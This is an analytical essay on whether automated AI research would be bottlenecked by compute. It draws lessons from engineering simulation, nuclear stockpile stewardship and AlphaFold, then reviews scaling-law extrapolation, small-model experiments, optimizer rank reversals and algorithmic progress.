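The total number of physical crash tests across the car industry has probably not fallen. TECOSIM's *History of crash tests*, published by a company that sells simulation services, estimates that a new model needed about 100 physical crash tests for approval in 1992 and needs 120 to 180 today. Over the same period, the number of regulations rose from fewer than ten to more than 60, so by these rough figures, crash tests per regulation fell from over ten to three or fewer. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, finds that all major carmakers still combine simulations with physical tests.

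### Nuclear weapons and proteins

The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in September 1992, after 1,054 tests. This was a political decision, made before weapons laboratories had simulations that could replace the tests. The government then created the Stockpile Stewardship Program to make sure that aging warheads would still work. The program's first large supercomputer reached a trillion operations per second in 1996. El Capitan, which began running at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 2024, is about 1.7 million times as fast.

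The nuclear weapons laboratories still do many physical experiments. They take warheads apart to look for signs of aging, X-ray mock warheads as they implode, and use conventional explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They can also check their simulations against records of past nuclear tests. The simulations have a limited task because the warheads in service have designs that are the same as, or close to, those the laboratories tested before 1992.

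Simulations can mislead researchers further from familiar conditions, as they did in fusion research at Livermore. Based on simulations, scientists there expected that by 2012 their giant laser could make a fuel pellet release more energy than the laser delivered to it. They did not succeed until December 2022, after ten more years of experiments and design changes. They had not learned everything they needed to know about such small pellets from decades of weapons tests.

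Computation has replaced experiments more successfully in one area of biology, finding the shapes of proteins. Proteins are chains of molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts many of these shapes accurately within minutes or hours. DeepMind and its partners have published over 200 million predictions, about a thousand times as many structures as laboratories had determined. A biologist who needs only the approximate shape of a protein can often skip the experiment.

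Structural biologists are doing more experiments even though AlphaFold 2 can predict protein structures. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, grew from about 170,000 entries at the end of 2020 to over 240,000 five years later. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, estimated in 2025 that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. This may be partly because more productive scientists adopted it sooner, but its predictions also make laboratory data easier to interpret.

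Newer programs also predict how a protein binds to a small molecule such as a drug. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025), Škrinjar and colleagues tested four of these programs on 2,600 structures released after the programs' training cutoff. Accuracy fell sharply for structures unlike the training data. Drug developers often care most about such cases, so they still need laboratory experiments.

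| Field | Period | Change in physical tests | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner wings | 1980–2005 | 77 wings to 11; tunnel testing for shaping the aircraft down 50% | Maximum lift, final designs, certification |
| Fighter aircraft | F-22 to F-35 | Over 40,000 tunnel hours to over 48,000 | Separated flow in hard maneuvers |
| Car approval | 1992 to recent years | About 100 crashes per model to 120–180 | Most legally required crashes |
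| US nuclear weapons | Since 1992 | Explosions stopped; other experiments continue | Aging materials, new physical conditions |
| Protein structures | 2020–2025 | More new structures determined than before | Unfamiliar binding, changes of shape |

Simulation often reduced the number of tests needed for a given result without reducing the total number run, because engineers took on harder designs, regulators asked for more, or scientists found new questions. This doesn't count against the fast-takeoff argument, because an AI laboratory that learned more from each experiment would benefit even if it still used all its chips.

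### Why simulators need checking

Engineers validate a simulator by checking it against reality for a particular purpose. Tinoco describes validation as an "on-going, never-ending" process. A program that predicts cruising drag well may fail at maximum lift, so engineers have to validate it separately for each use.

Simulators are more reliable for comparing two designs than for predicting exact numbers. At Boeing, calculated drag differed from measured drag by about the same amount across many designs, so engineers added a single correction and relied on the differences between designs. Suppose wings A and B have a true drag of 250 and 245, and the program underestimates both by 10. Its results still correctly show that B has less drag. But if wing C has a true drag of 252 and the program underestimates it by 20, because it leaves out some eddies that form only on that wing, C's estimate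 is 232. C then looks like the best of the three wings when it is the worst. The more unusual a design is, the more likely it is to have its own error of this kind.

A good record on earlier designs therefore does not fully guarantee that a simulation will be accurate on a new one. Raj describes a simulation of the F-22 in which engineers used a coarse grid around the tail fins to save computing time. When they compared the results with test data, they found that the predicted pressure fluctuations were far too small. In AIAA's *Aircraft Designs Test the Limits of Regulation, CFD Software Simulation* (2016), an industry speaker says that companies design whole airplanes with CFD and expect physical tests to reveal only small differences, but that "we are often wrong."

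Expert judgment can replace some of this checking. Tinoco discusses a workshop in which teams predicted how a small cover, placed where the wing meets the body, would change an aircraft's drag. All of them used programs that engineers considered validated, yet their answers varied widely. Some predicted an implausibly large patch of separated air. Once Tinoco left these predictions out, the rest agreed much better, and a NASA wind-tunnel test in October 2007, more than a year later, confirmed them. Nobody could be sure that this judgment was right until NASA ran the test.

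The need for confirmation limits how much a simulator can save. Suppose a team has n candidate designs, a simulation costs c times as much as a physical test, and the k best designs need physical tests afterwards. Compared with testing every design, the team reduces its costs by a factor of

n / (nc + k)

Suppose simulating a design costs 1% as much as physically testing it. If engineers simulate 100 designs and test five finalists, the total cost equals that of six physical tests instead of 100, a reduction by a factor of about 17. Free simulation would raise that factor only to 20, while a simulator accurate enough to leave one finalist, at the same 1% cost, would raise it to 50. In this example, better accuracy saves more than cheaper simulation, but engineers can establish accuracy only by comparing predictions with enough physical tests.

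### What would replace the simulator in AI research?

In most of these fields, computing replaced something more expensive, such as a prototype or time in a wind tunnel. A complex crash simulation at BMW can occupy about 300 processors for 30 hours, but it costs much less than destroying a car. An AI laboratory that is short of compute can't make the same trade. Its experiments are already calculations, and a program that reproduced every step of a training run would need as much computation as the run itself. The laboratory instead needs a theory that predicts the result with little computation, or a small model that can stand in for a large one.

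A small training run is more like a wind tunnel test than a CFD simulation, because a wind tunnel also tests a small model to learn about a large one. Engineers know that air flows in the same pattern around a model and an aircraft if they have the same shape, Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) and Reynolds number, which rises with size and speed. Most tunnels can't reach the Reynolds numbers of real flight, so engineers correct the results. In an example from Tinoco, Boeing used CFD to correct for an increase in Reynolds number from 3 million to 40 million, a factor of 13. Machine learning has no comparable law for predicting when a small model will behave like a large one, although researchers can extrapolate some results using empirical scaling laws.

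Fluid dynamics also has good theories that take little compute to apply. Physicists have known the basic equations of airflow since the nineteenth century, and engineers derived simpler versions by leaving out effects that matter little in certain conditions. According to Raj, some of the simplest programs run in seconds or minutes on a workstation and usually give good estimates if the air stays attached to the wing. Slotnick and colleagues report that better algorithms have traditionally contributed as much to CFD as better computers have. This is strong evidence that thought can save a great deal of compute when researchers know which details they can ignore.

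Turbulence has been much harder to simplify. Engineers have proposed many turbulence models over several decades, but none works reliably for separated flow. Philippe Spalart, a leading expert on turbulence quoted by Raj, thinks it unlikely that even a complex model of this kind ever will. The most promising alternative is to calculate more of the eddies, which takes much more compute. Calculating all of them, even for a single wing, may not be feasible until around 2080. If training a frontier model resembles separated flow more than smooth flow, large numbers of automated researchers may not find a theory that needs little compute and can replace large experiments.

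Researchers can also train a surrogate on past results without understanding why it works. WardsAuto's *BMW Using AI to Plan Crash Test Performance on Drawing Board* reports that BMW began trying this in 2019 with software that learned to predict the force on a passenger's shin in a crash. Such surrogates need many examples. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. No AI laboratory has anywhere near that many frontier training runs. A laboratory can produce thousands of small runs, but a surrogate trained on them could miss whatever appears only in large models.

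When an AI laboratory trains a new frontier model for release, it can check the predictions from its small experiments against the result without using additional research compute. But it trains only a few such models a year. If automated researchers produced new predictive theories every week, they would have to use scarce compute for additional large training runs or wait months to find out which theories were right.

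## How can AI researchers learn more from less compute?

The most direct way to save research compute is to experiment on small models and use the results to predict how a large one will behave. The saving depends on how many times smaller than a frontier run an experiment can be and still predict the frontier result. This number is the extrapolation factor, x. If x is 100, a laboratory can run 100 experiments with the compute of one frontier run. Researchers can also stop weak experiments early, get more information from each run, and think harder before starting one. Abundant AI labor would help researchers take any of these methods further only if a shortage of labor limits that method today.

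### Predicting a large run from small ones

Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, and researchers measure the errors with a number called the loss. As training compute C grows, the loss falls along a curve close to a power law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

E is a floor that more compute can't lower, A sets the scale, and α determines how fast the loss approaches the floor. Researchers train several small models, fit E, A and α to their losses, and calculate the loss for a larger C. An early paper on the method, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), left out the floor and estimated α at about 0.054. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies without a floor find an α of about 0.05, while a fit with a floor gives about 0.154.

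Suppose the true α is 0.154, but researchers estimate it at 0.144. The largest of their small runs has a loss 1 unit above the floor, and they want to predict the loss of a run with x times as much compute.

| x | True distance from floor | Predicted distance | Error | Equivalent error in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2% | 1.16-fold |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 5% | 1.35-fold |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 7% | 1.57-fold |
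| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 10% | 1.82-fold |

The last column equals x^(0.01/0.154). At x = 10,000 it is 1.82, so the researchers expect the large model to do only as well as if it had about 55% of its actual compute. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent makes the forecast's range widen with the logarithm of the extrapolation distance.

A new training method that saves 20% of compute is equivalent to having 1.25 times as much compute. In this example, the error is smaller than that gain at x = 10 but larger at x = 100, so researchers could easily miss a useful discovery. This is less of a problem if the same error affects the old and new methods, because it then cancels out when they are compared, as Boeing's drag errors mostly did.

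OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success in predicting a large model's performance from smaller ones. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI very accurately predicted its final loss on OpenAI's internal code, using models trained with at most 1/10,000 of the compute. From models trained with at most 1/1,000 of the compute, OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The main error was on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

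OpenAI was predicting how well one known training recipe would work. Research usually requires choosing the better of two recipes, which is harder when their performance differs by less than the forecast's error.

Better formulas can reduce that error without any new training. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a new equation for how loss depends on model size and data, and tests it on an existing collection of training runs. Fitted only to the low-compute runs, the equation predicted the loss of 112 high-compute runs with an average error of 0.6%, about a quarter of the error of the most widely used formula. Abundant AI labor could speed up this kind of work.

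Predicting benchmark accuracy is harder than predicting loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy to within 3 percentage points on average, but only for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those used to fit the predictions.

### The work behind small experiments

In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues argue that poor tuning led many researchers to conclude wrongly that very small models were useless for predictions about larger ones. Tuning means choosing hyperparameters, the settings for training a model, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and tested their predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations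 of hyperparameters at each size, they couldn't find a reliable scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and it predicted well only with 256.

Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. To have a 95% chance of finding one, a researcher needs about 37 random tries at the smaller size but only 10 at the larger.

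The extra tries cost little compute. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one processor, and 65,536 such runs cost as much as one run with a billion parameters. (Compute rises with the square of model size here, because larger models also train on proportionally more text.)

Careless small experiments have led laboratories to waste compute on large models. A 2020 paper on scaling laws recommended increasing model size much faster than training data, so laboratories trained several early models on too little text. A 2022 study found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues report that later work traced the disagreement to details such as how researchers counted parameters and tuned settings, which suggests that more careful work on small models could have prevented the mistake.

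Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle: where in a model to put the layers that keep its internal numbers at a stable size. They trained 1,535 small models, using about as much compute as 4.6 training runs of a billion-parameter model, and got the accepted answer. But they knew that answer in advance, so this is a weaker test than predicting the answer to an open question.

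Better tuning does not remove statistical noise. Lourie and colleagues fitted the scaling law to several independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, and their estimates of the floor varied widely. When two designs are compared at sizes far beyond the data, the result depends mostly on their estimated floors. In the test above, the accepted design remained better at large sizes if both designs had the same floor, but eventually lost if they had separate floors. More labor can improve what researchers learn from small experiments up to this statistical limit, but learning more than that requires more runs or larger ones.

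### Reinforcement learning and training data

After learning from text, modern models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training makes successful behavior more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the share of problems solved, R, to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

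R₀ is the starting score, R_max is the ceiling the method approaches, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. B controls how steeply the score rises.

They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000 hours. For a larger model, they extrapolated from 16,000 hours to 45,000. These predictions save some of the compute for a run, but an extrapolation factor of two or three is much smaller than OpenAI's 10,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds that predictions up to twice the compute are very reliable in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning.

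Khatri and colleagues needed over 400,000 processor-hours to develop and test their approach. They repeated the same run three times and found that estimates of the ceiling were uncertain by about 0.02. A small improvement could be lost in that noise, and further analysis of the same data would not reveal it. Compute therefore seems to limit this method more than labor does, at least until someone finds a way to extrapolate from much smaller runs.

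To choose training data, researchers need to know which dataset will do best, but not its exact score. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets, 14 model sizes and three random starting points. In about 80% of pairs, the dataset that did better with 150-million-parameter models also did better with billion-parameter models. Each 150-million-parameter run used about 1/44 of the compute of a billion-parameter run.

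Eight more elaborate methods, which fitted scaling laws across several model sizes, did no better than this simple ranking. Millions of AI researchers might still find a better method. The largest models in the study were also far smaller than frontier models.

### Copying settings to larger models

Tuning a frontier model directly would be extremely expensive because each combination of settings would need its own large training run. Researchers would like to tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one, but the best settings often change with size. In an example from *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate changed about tenfold as the network's layers widened from 256 units to 8,192.

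This happens because wider layers add up more numbers. The sum of n random numbers that average zero typically grows in proportion to √n. Dividing the sum by √n keeps its size stable, so the setting that works best for n = 100 also works for n = 10,000. μTransfer applies the same idea throughout a model. It adjusts the starting values and learning rate of each kind of layer so that training changes every layer by a similar amount at any width.

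*Tensor Programs V* used this method to tune a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and tuning took 7% as much compute as training it. The method did not work for settings that prevent a model from memorizing its training data.

Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple later extended the approach to models with more layers, larger batches of data and longer training in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025). They copied settings from a 50-million-parameter model to a run with about 600 times the compute. They also tuned 13 types of component separately. Without this separate tuning, the small model needed 2.3 times as much training to match the result, but the large one needed only 1.32 times as much, so most of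 the advantage disappeared with scale.

Progress on these methods depends heavily on labor. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found and corrected an error in the mathematics of an earlier version, and researchers can test such corrections on models that take little compute to train. But once tuning takes only 7% as much compute as training, eliminating it would save little more. The larger benefit is that researchers can compare new ideas on small models without badly chosen settings distorting the results.

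The next table compares how far researchers have extrapolated when testing these predictions. Larger extrapolations may also work. The target models were often far smaller than today's frontier models.

| What researchers predicted | Extrapolation factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's final loss | 10,000 | Very accurate (OpenAI) |
| Good training settings | About 600 | No further tuning needed (Mlodozeniec and colleagues) |
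| The better of two datasets | About 44 | Correct about 80% of the time (Magnusson and colleagues) |
| Accuracy on benchmarks | Up to 6.7 | Within 3 points on average (*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*) |
| Results of reinforcement learning | 2 to 2.8 | Close for stable methods (Khatri and colleagues) |

### Stopping weak experiments early

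A laboratory with enough compute for four full experiments can test four ideas from start to finish. With successive halving, a standard method for allocating compute, it can start with 64 ideas. It gives each idea a training run of 1/64 of the full length, drops the worse half, and extends the remaining runs to twice their length. It then keeps halving the number of runs and doubling their length until one remains.

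| Round | Versions still running | Share of full length reached | Compute used, in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1/64 | 1 |
| 2 | 32 | 1/32 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 1/16 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 1/8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The total compute equals four full runs. If the value of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of four will on average be 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 about 2.3. The laboratory therefore gets a little over twice the improvement from the same compute, but someone has to think of and code 16 times as many ideas. When people do this work, the extra ideas may cost more than they are worth. They would be cheap with abundant AI labor, so labor limits this method today.

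However, the returns diminish quickly. Another 16-fold increase, to 1,024 ideas, would raise the best idea only to about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the value of ideas instead follows a Pareto distribution, as in Jones's theory, each 16-fold increase multiplies the value of the best idea by the same factor.

All this assumes that early results predict final ones. If the laboratory chose the best version after the first round, its expected gain would be 2.3 standard deviations times the correlation between early and final scores. With a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.2 standard deviations, barely better than testing four ideas fully. Later rounds can correct some mistakes, but they can't bring back a good idea that the laboratory has dropped.

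Magnusson and colleagues found that unfinished runs predicted the better dataset as well as finished runs that had used the same compute. In reinforcement learning, early scores can be less reliable. Khatri and colleagues found that training on larger batches or letting the model write longer answers slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score. Successive halving, which repeatedly drops the lowest-scoring runs, might eliminate runs that use either change. It would be better to fit a curve to each run and keep those with the highest predicted ceilings, though the runs must be long enough to estimate the ceiling.

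### More information from each run

Laboratories can screen ideas with small models and test only the best with large ones. Suppose researchers screened the 25 datasets from *DataDecide* with 150-million-parameter models, then trained billion-parameter models on the best three. This would use about as much compute as 3.6 large runs, roughly a seventh of what they would need to train a large model on every dataset.

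Lourie and colleagues also worked out how best to divide a budget among model sizes. If a researcher tries M combinations of settings at one size, the expected error from imperfect tuning is proportional to M^(−2/γ), where γ is the number of settings that effectively matter. Doubling M divides the error by four if γ is 1, but only by about 1.4 if γ is 4. Because γ falls as models grow, a good plan usually has many small runs and few large ones. They have not yet tested the full procedure.

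Random variation between training runs also wastes compute. Magnusson and colleagues found that benchmark scores could vary with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a researcher would need 32 runs of each of two methods for a true difference of 1 point to be twice its standard error. With a standard deviation of 1 point, eight runs of each would be enough.

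A better measure can provide much of this improvement without more compute. A small model may get almost every programming problem wrong, so counting its correct answers reveals little. But one training method may still raise the probability that the model gives to the correct answer from 1% to 2%. When Magnusson and colleagues measured this probability instead, their accuracy in using small models to pick the better dataset for two coding benchmarks rose from little better than guessing to about 80%. On several benchmarks, they achieved over 80% with 0.01% of the large model's compute. The same change did not help with two mathematics benchmarks.

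Researchers can also reuse old experiments. *DataDecide* took about 820,000 processor-hours, and its team released more than 30,000 saved versions of the models, so others can test new measures without training the models again. Laboratories have far larger private collections. Studying old runs takes little compute but a lot of reading and analysis, so labor is probably a major limit. Automated researchers could examine every past run for results that people had no time to notice, but they would still need new experiments to learn about methods nobody has tried.

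### More thought before each run

If one idea in ten works, a lab needs ten experiments on average to find a success. If its researchers could tell in advance which ideas would fail, they would need only one. Better selection could therefore raise successes per unit of compute at most tenfold, unless the researchers also came up with more valuable ideas.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that laboratories have plenty of ideas but are short of compute. It quotes Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, who said that researchers had long lists of ideas to try. He guessed that work on Google's Gemini models would go about five times as fast with ten times the compute. If research follows a Cobb-Douglas function with constant returns to scale, his guess implies an exponent of 0.7 on compute and 0.3 on labor. Then 900 times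 the labor would make research about eight times as fast, compared with 30 times as fast if the exponents were equal. The estimate rests on one person's offhand guess and on the assumed formula.

A laboratory with a long list of ideas can keep its chips busy, but it may still choose or design its experiments poorly. Douglas himself said that much of the work is understanding why an idea failed. More labor could therefore help even if no chip is idle. Automated researchers would also use chips, however. If they took 10% of the compute that experiments now use, they would have to make the remaining compute about 11% more productive to break even. Inference Magazine infers that AI researchers would be worth running only if their ideas were better than those of the best people, but an AI that only prevented failed experiments could also be worth the compute it used.

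Bugs waste some experiments. In reinforcement learning, one program typically generates answers and another trains the model on them, and small differences in their arithmetic can distort training. Khatri and colleagues found that using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, though the change mattered much less after they had added their other improvements. Abundant labor would provide the careful checking needed to prevent such errors, but the gain is limited by how much compute bugs now waste. If a fifth of a laboratory's compute goes to spoiled runs, eliminating every bug would give it only 25% more useful experiments.

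Theory could save more compute. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts how fast loss falls with more training data from two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between words weakens with distance (β), and how quickly a word becomes more predictable as the model sees more of the preceding text (γ). The predicted exponent is γ/(2β). In principle, researchers could use such a formula to compare datasets without a long series of training runs. But estimating γ in the paper still required training models, so the theory reduces but doesn't eliminate the need for experiments. Labor probably limits theoretical work more than it limits the other methods here, though nobody knows how much of AI training a simple theory could explain.

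Laboratories can also speed up the calculations. Engineers write low-level programs, called kernels, that control how a chip does its arithmetic. Inference Magazine reports that in a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, one AI model wrote a faster kernel than any of the human experts did. Laboratories can also keep chips busy more of the time. Khatri and colleagues trained much more efficiently when the program that generated answers kept working instead of waiting for each update. Skilled labor limits this work, and engineers can test most changes quickly on a few chips. But if experiments now use 40% of the chips' maximum speed, perfect code could make them at most 2.5 times as fast without changing the calculations.

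### Does only one route have to work?

Laboratories can also shift effort to research that doesn't need large training runs, such as scaffolding. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which individual improvements to scaffolding, prompting or fine-tuning often helped in a particular domain as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and occasionally as much as increasing it about 100-fold. Gains in different domains don't necessarily add up to a model that is better at everything.

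Testing scaffolding still takes some compute, because the model has to attempt many tasks. Suppose a test has 500 tasks that each take a million tokens. At the earlier figure of 200 billion operations per token, one H100 would need about three days to run the test. A laboratory that set aside 100,000 H100s could run about 33,000 tests a day. Even if the chips were ten times less efficient at this work, human researchers could hardly think of enough changes to use all that capacity. Labor is therefore the main limit on small changes to scaffolding, although tests with much longer tasks would take more compute.

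Research on data is in between. People can inspect a dataset or write filtering rules with little compute, but measuring their effect on a model takes training runs. Generating new data with AI systems also takes compute.

Forethought calls CES a "weakest link" model and prefers a "strongest link" view, in which only one route has to work. It expects laboratories to use whichever route compute limits least, so compute would prevent an explosion only if it limited every route.

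Skeptics can answer that each route may have its own ceiling. If the best route allows research at eight times today's pace and the others allow three and five times, a laboratory that picks the best one is still limited to eight. Even if the contributions added up, they would reach only 16. Adding routes raises the overall limit, but removing it requires a route that has no ceiling and avoids steep diminishing returns. Scaffolding, for example, might need almost no compute but stop helping once it has brought out most of what the underlying model can do.

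Better algorithms could raise these ceilings over time. Forethought points out that when algorithmic efficiency doubles, so that a given capability takes half the training compute, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that capability. This takes no labor beyond what produced the better algorithm. Greater efficiency helps less if research keeps requiring experiments near the size of the largest training runs.

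Some of the savings also multiply. Four independent methods that each increased the results per unit of compute by a factor of 2.3 would together almost achieve the 30-fold gain from the earlier list of research techniques. Faster kernels and better predictions from small models could combine in this way, because faster kernels reduce the compute time per calculation and better predictions reduce the number of calculations.

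When methods prevent the same waste, their savings do not multiply. If researchers could predict perfectly which ideas would fail, successive halving would have no failures left to stop early. Forethought thinks a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible, partly because of conversations with AI researchers about these methods, but it does not measure the methods' combined savings.

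## What can be learned only near frontier scale?

Most ways of saving research compute depend on small models behaving enough like large ones that researchers can use them to choose between methods. This fails when an ability, a training problem or a method's advantage appears only at large scale. Each such case limits the extrapolation factor x, because experiments below a certain size are uninformative or misleading.

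### Abilities that small models lack

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models over a wide range of sizes scored close to zero, and still larger models did much better. Nobody could have predicted that improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer consists of five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Steady progress on individual tokens would look like a jump to a researcher who counted only correct answers.

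A laboratory can save compute if something measurable in a small model improves before the final score does. The probability that a model gives to the correct answer sometimes provides this early signal, as the *DataDecide* results on coding showed. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues instead trained small models further on the task itself. This made the jump in score appear in less capable models, and in some cases they could predict it for models trained with up to four times as much compute. That range is little help to a laboratory that needs to predict results at 1,000 times the compute.

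Loss doesn't always predict test scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalyzed published data in 2025 and found that scores on particular tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. A method that reliably lowers loss may therefore disappoint on the tasks a laboratory cares about.

Reinforcement learning needs a capable model to start from, because it can strengthen only behavior that sometimes succeeds. If a model makes 16 attempts at each task and 10% of attempts succeed, about 81% of tasks yield at least one success to learn from. At a success rate of 1%, this share falls to 15%, and at 0.01% to less than 0.2%. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites several works in which the performance of small models trained with reinforcement learning leveled off far below that of larger ones, but describes the evidence as suggestive rather than conclusive. Researchers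 can give small models easier tasks, though the best method for easy tasks may not be the best for hard ones.

Large training runs can also become unstable, with the loss suddenly rising and sometimes never recovering. In 2023, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two known instabilities in small models by raising the learning rate, and found that the usual remedies worked there too. Small models can therefore help researchers study instabilities, but this team already knew what to look for. A new kind of instability may first appear in a large run, and researchers could try to reproduce it in a small one only after seeing it there.

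### Rankings that change with scale

A misleading small experiment can do more harm than an inconclusive one. Some of the best measurements of this problem come from comparisons of optimizers, the rules that determine how each training step changes a model's parameters. Most developers of language models have used AdamW, which adjusts every parameter separately, but inventors of newer optimizers often claim that theirs reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

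Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten alternatives against AdamW on models with 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters. Part of the alternatives' claimed advantage came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast at the smallest size but only 1.1 times as fast at the largest. These speedups are based on how much text a model needs, but the best new optimizers can take up to 10% more computation per step, which could cancel the whole gain at the largest size.

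With the same amount of text per parameter, the largest model takes about 85 times as much compute to train as the smallest. So at an x of 85, a 10% gain on the largest model looked like a 40% gain on the smallest. If the trend continued, the new optimizers would be useless at frontier scale, but Wen and colleagues did not test any model above 1.2 billion parameters. The developers of Kimi K2, a much larger Chinese model, still chose a variant of Muon, one of the ten optimizers.

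The ranking also changed with the length of training. Muon was best when models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common recommendation, but the optimizers Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times that ratio. The order could also change late in a single run, as the learning rate fell. A laboratory that stops weak experiments early, as in successive halving, could therefore drop the one that would have finished best.

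*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) concludes that researchers need to vary model size and text per parameter separately, because a method can do well as one grows and badly as the other does. Training every combination of the four model sizes and four ratios of text to parameters that Wen and colleagues used would take about 2.4 times as much compute as the largest single run. About 80% of that compute would go to the largest model, which a laboratory would most like to avoid training.

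*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar reversal. Some optimizers that use only the direction of each adjustment, not its size, beat AdamW in smaller models trained on large batches of text, but lost this advantage in a model with 720 million parameters. The overall winners, AdEMAMix and MARS, also differed from those of Wen and colleagues, who attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. Most of the tuning in the 2025 benchmark used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, which suit a few chips, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000, which suit many. A laboratory that divided its chips among thousands of tiny experiments might likewise select methods that work best on a few chips.

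The best way to choose training data can also reverse with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that removing low-quality text helps when compute is limited, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

Small experiments are still useful despite these reversals. Wen and colleagues found that the best optimizers for models below about half a billion parameters consistently belonged to one family, which adjusts whole blocks of parameters together. Small runs were enough to identify that family, although they overstated its advantage and did not settle which member was best.

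### How much past progress depended on scale

Rank reversals in optimizers involve fairly small gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the largest improvements in language models also depended on scale. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. If all these improvements worked equally well at every size, researchers should be able to reproduce most of the saving in small models.

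Gundlach and colleagues experimented on a small Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. They changed one part at a time and measured how much more or less compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions, ways of encoding word order, normalization layers, learning-rate schedules and optimizers. Most of these innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and some saved almost none.

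The innovations and the switch from the LSTM, an older architecture, to the Transformer together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings would have given a factor of 21.7, so a laboratory that tests each change separately can greatly overestimate their combined effect. Even after adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters at a time, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a saving of less than 100-fold at small scale.

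They then trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Both followed the power law for loss described earlier, with an exponent α of 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. To see what this difference implies, suppose an LSTM reaches some loss with compute C. If we set the two formulas for loss equal, the compute that a Transformer needs is proportional to C^(0.067/0.093). The saving, which is C divided by that amount, is therefore proportional to

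C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. Based on the fitted curves, the advantage is about 7-fold for a training run of 10^16 operations. It is an estimated 352-fold for an early Transformer at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the figure Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. Later changes to the Transformer raised the exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093.

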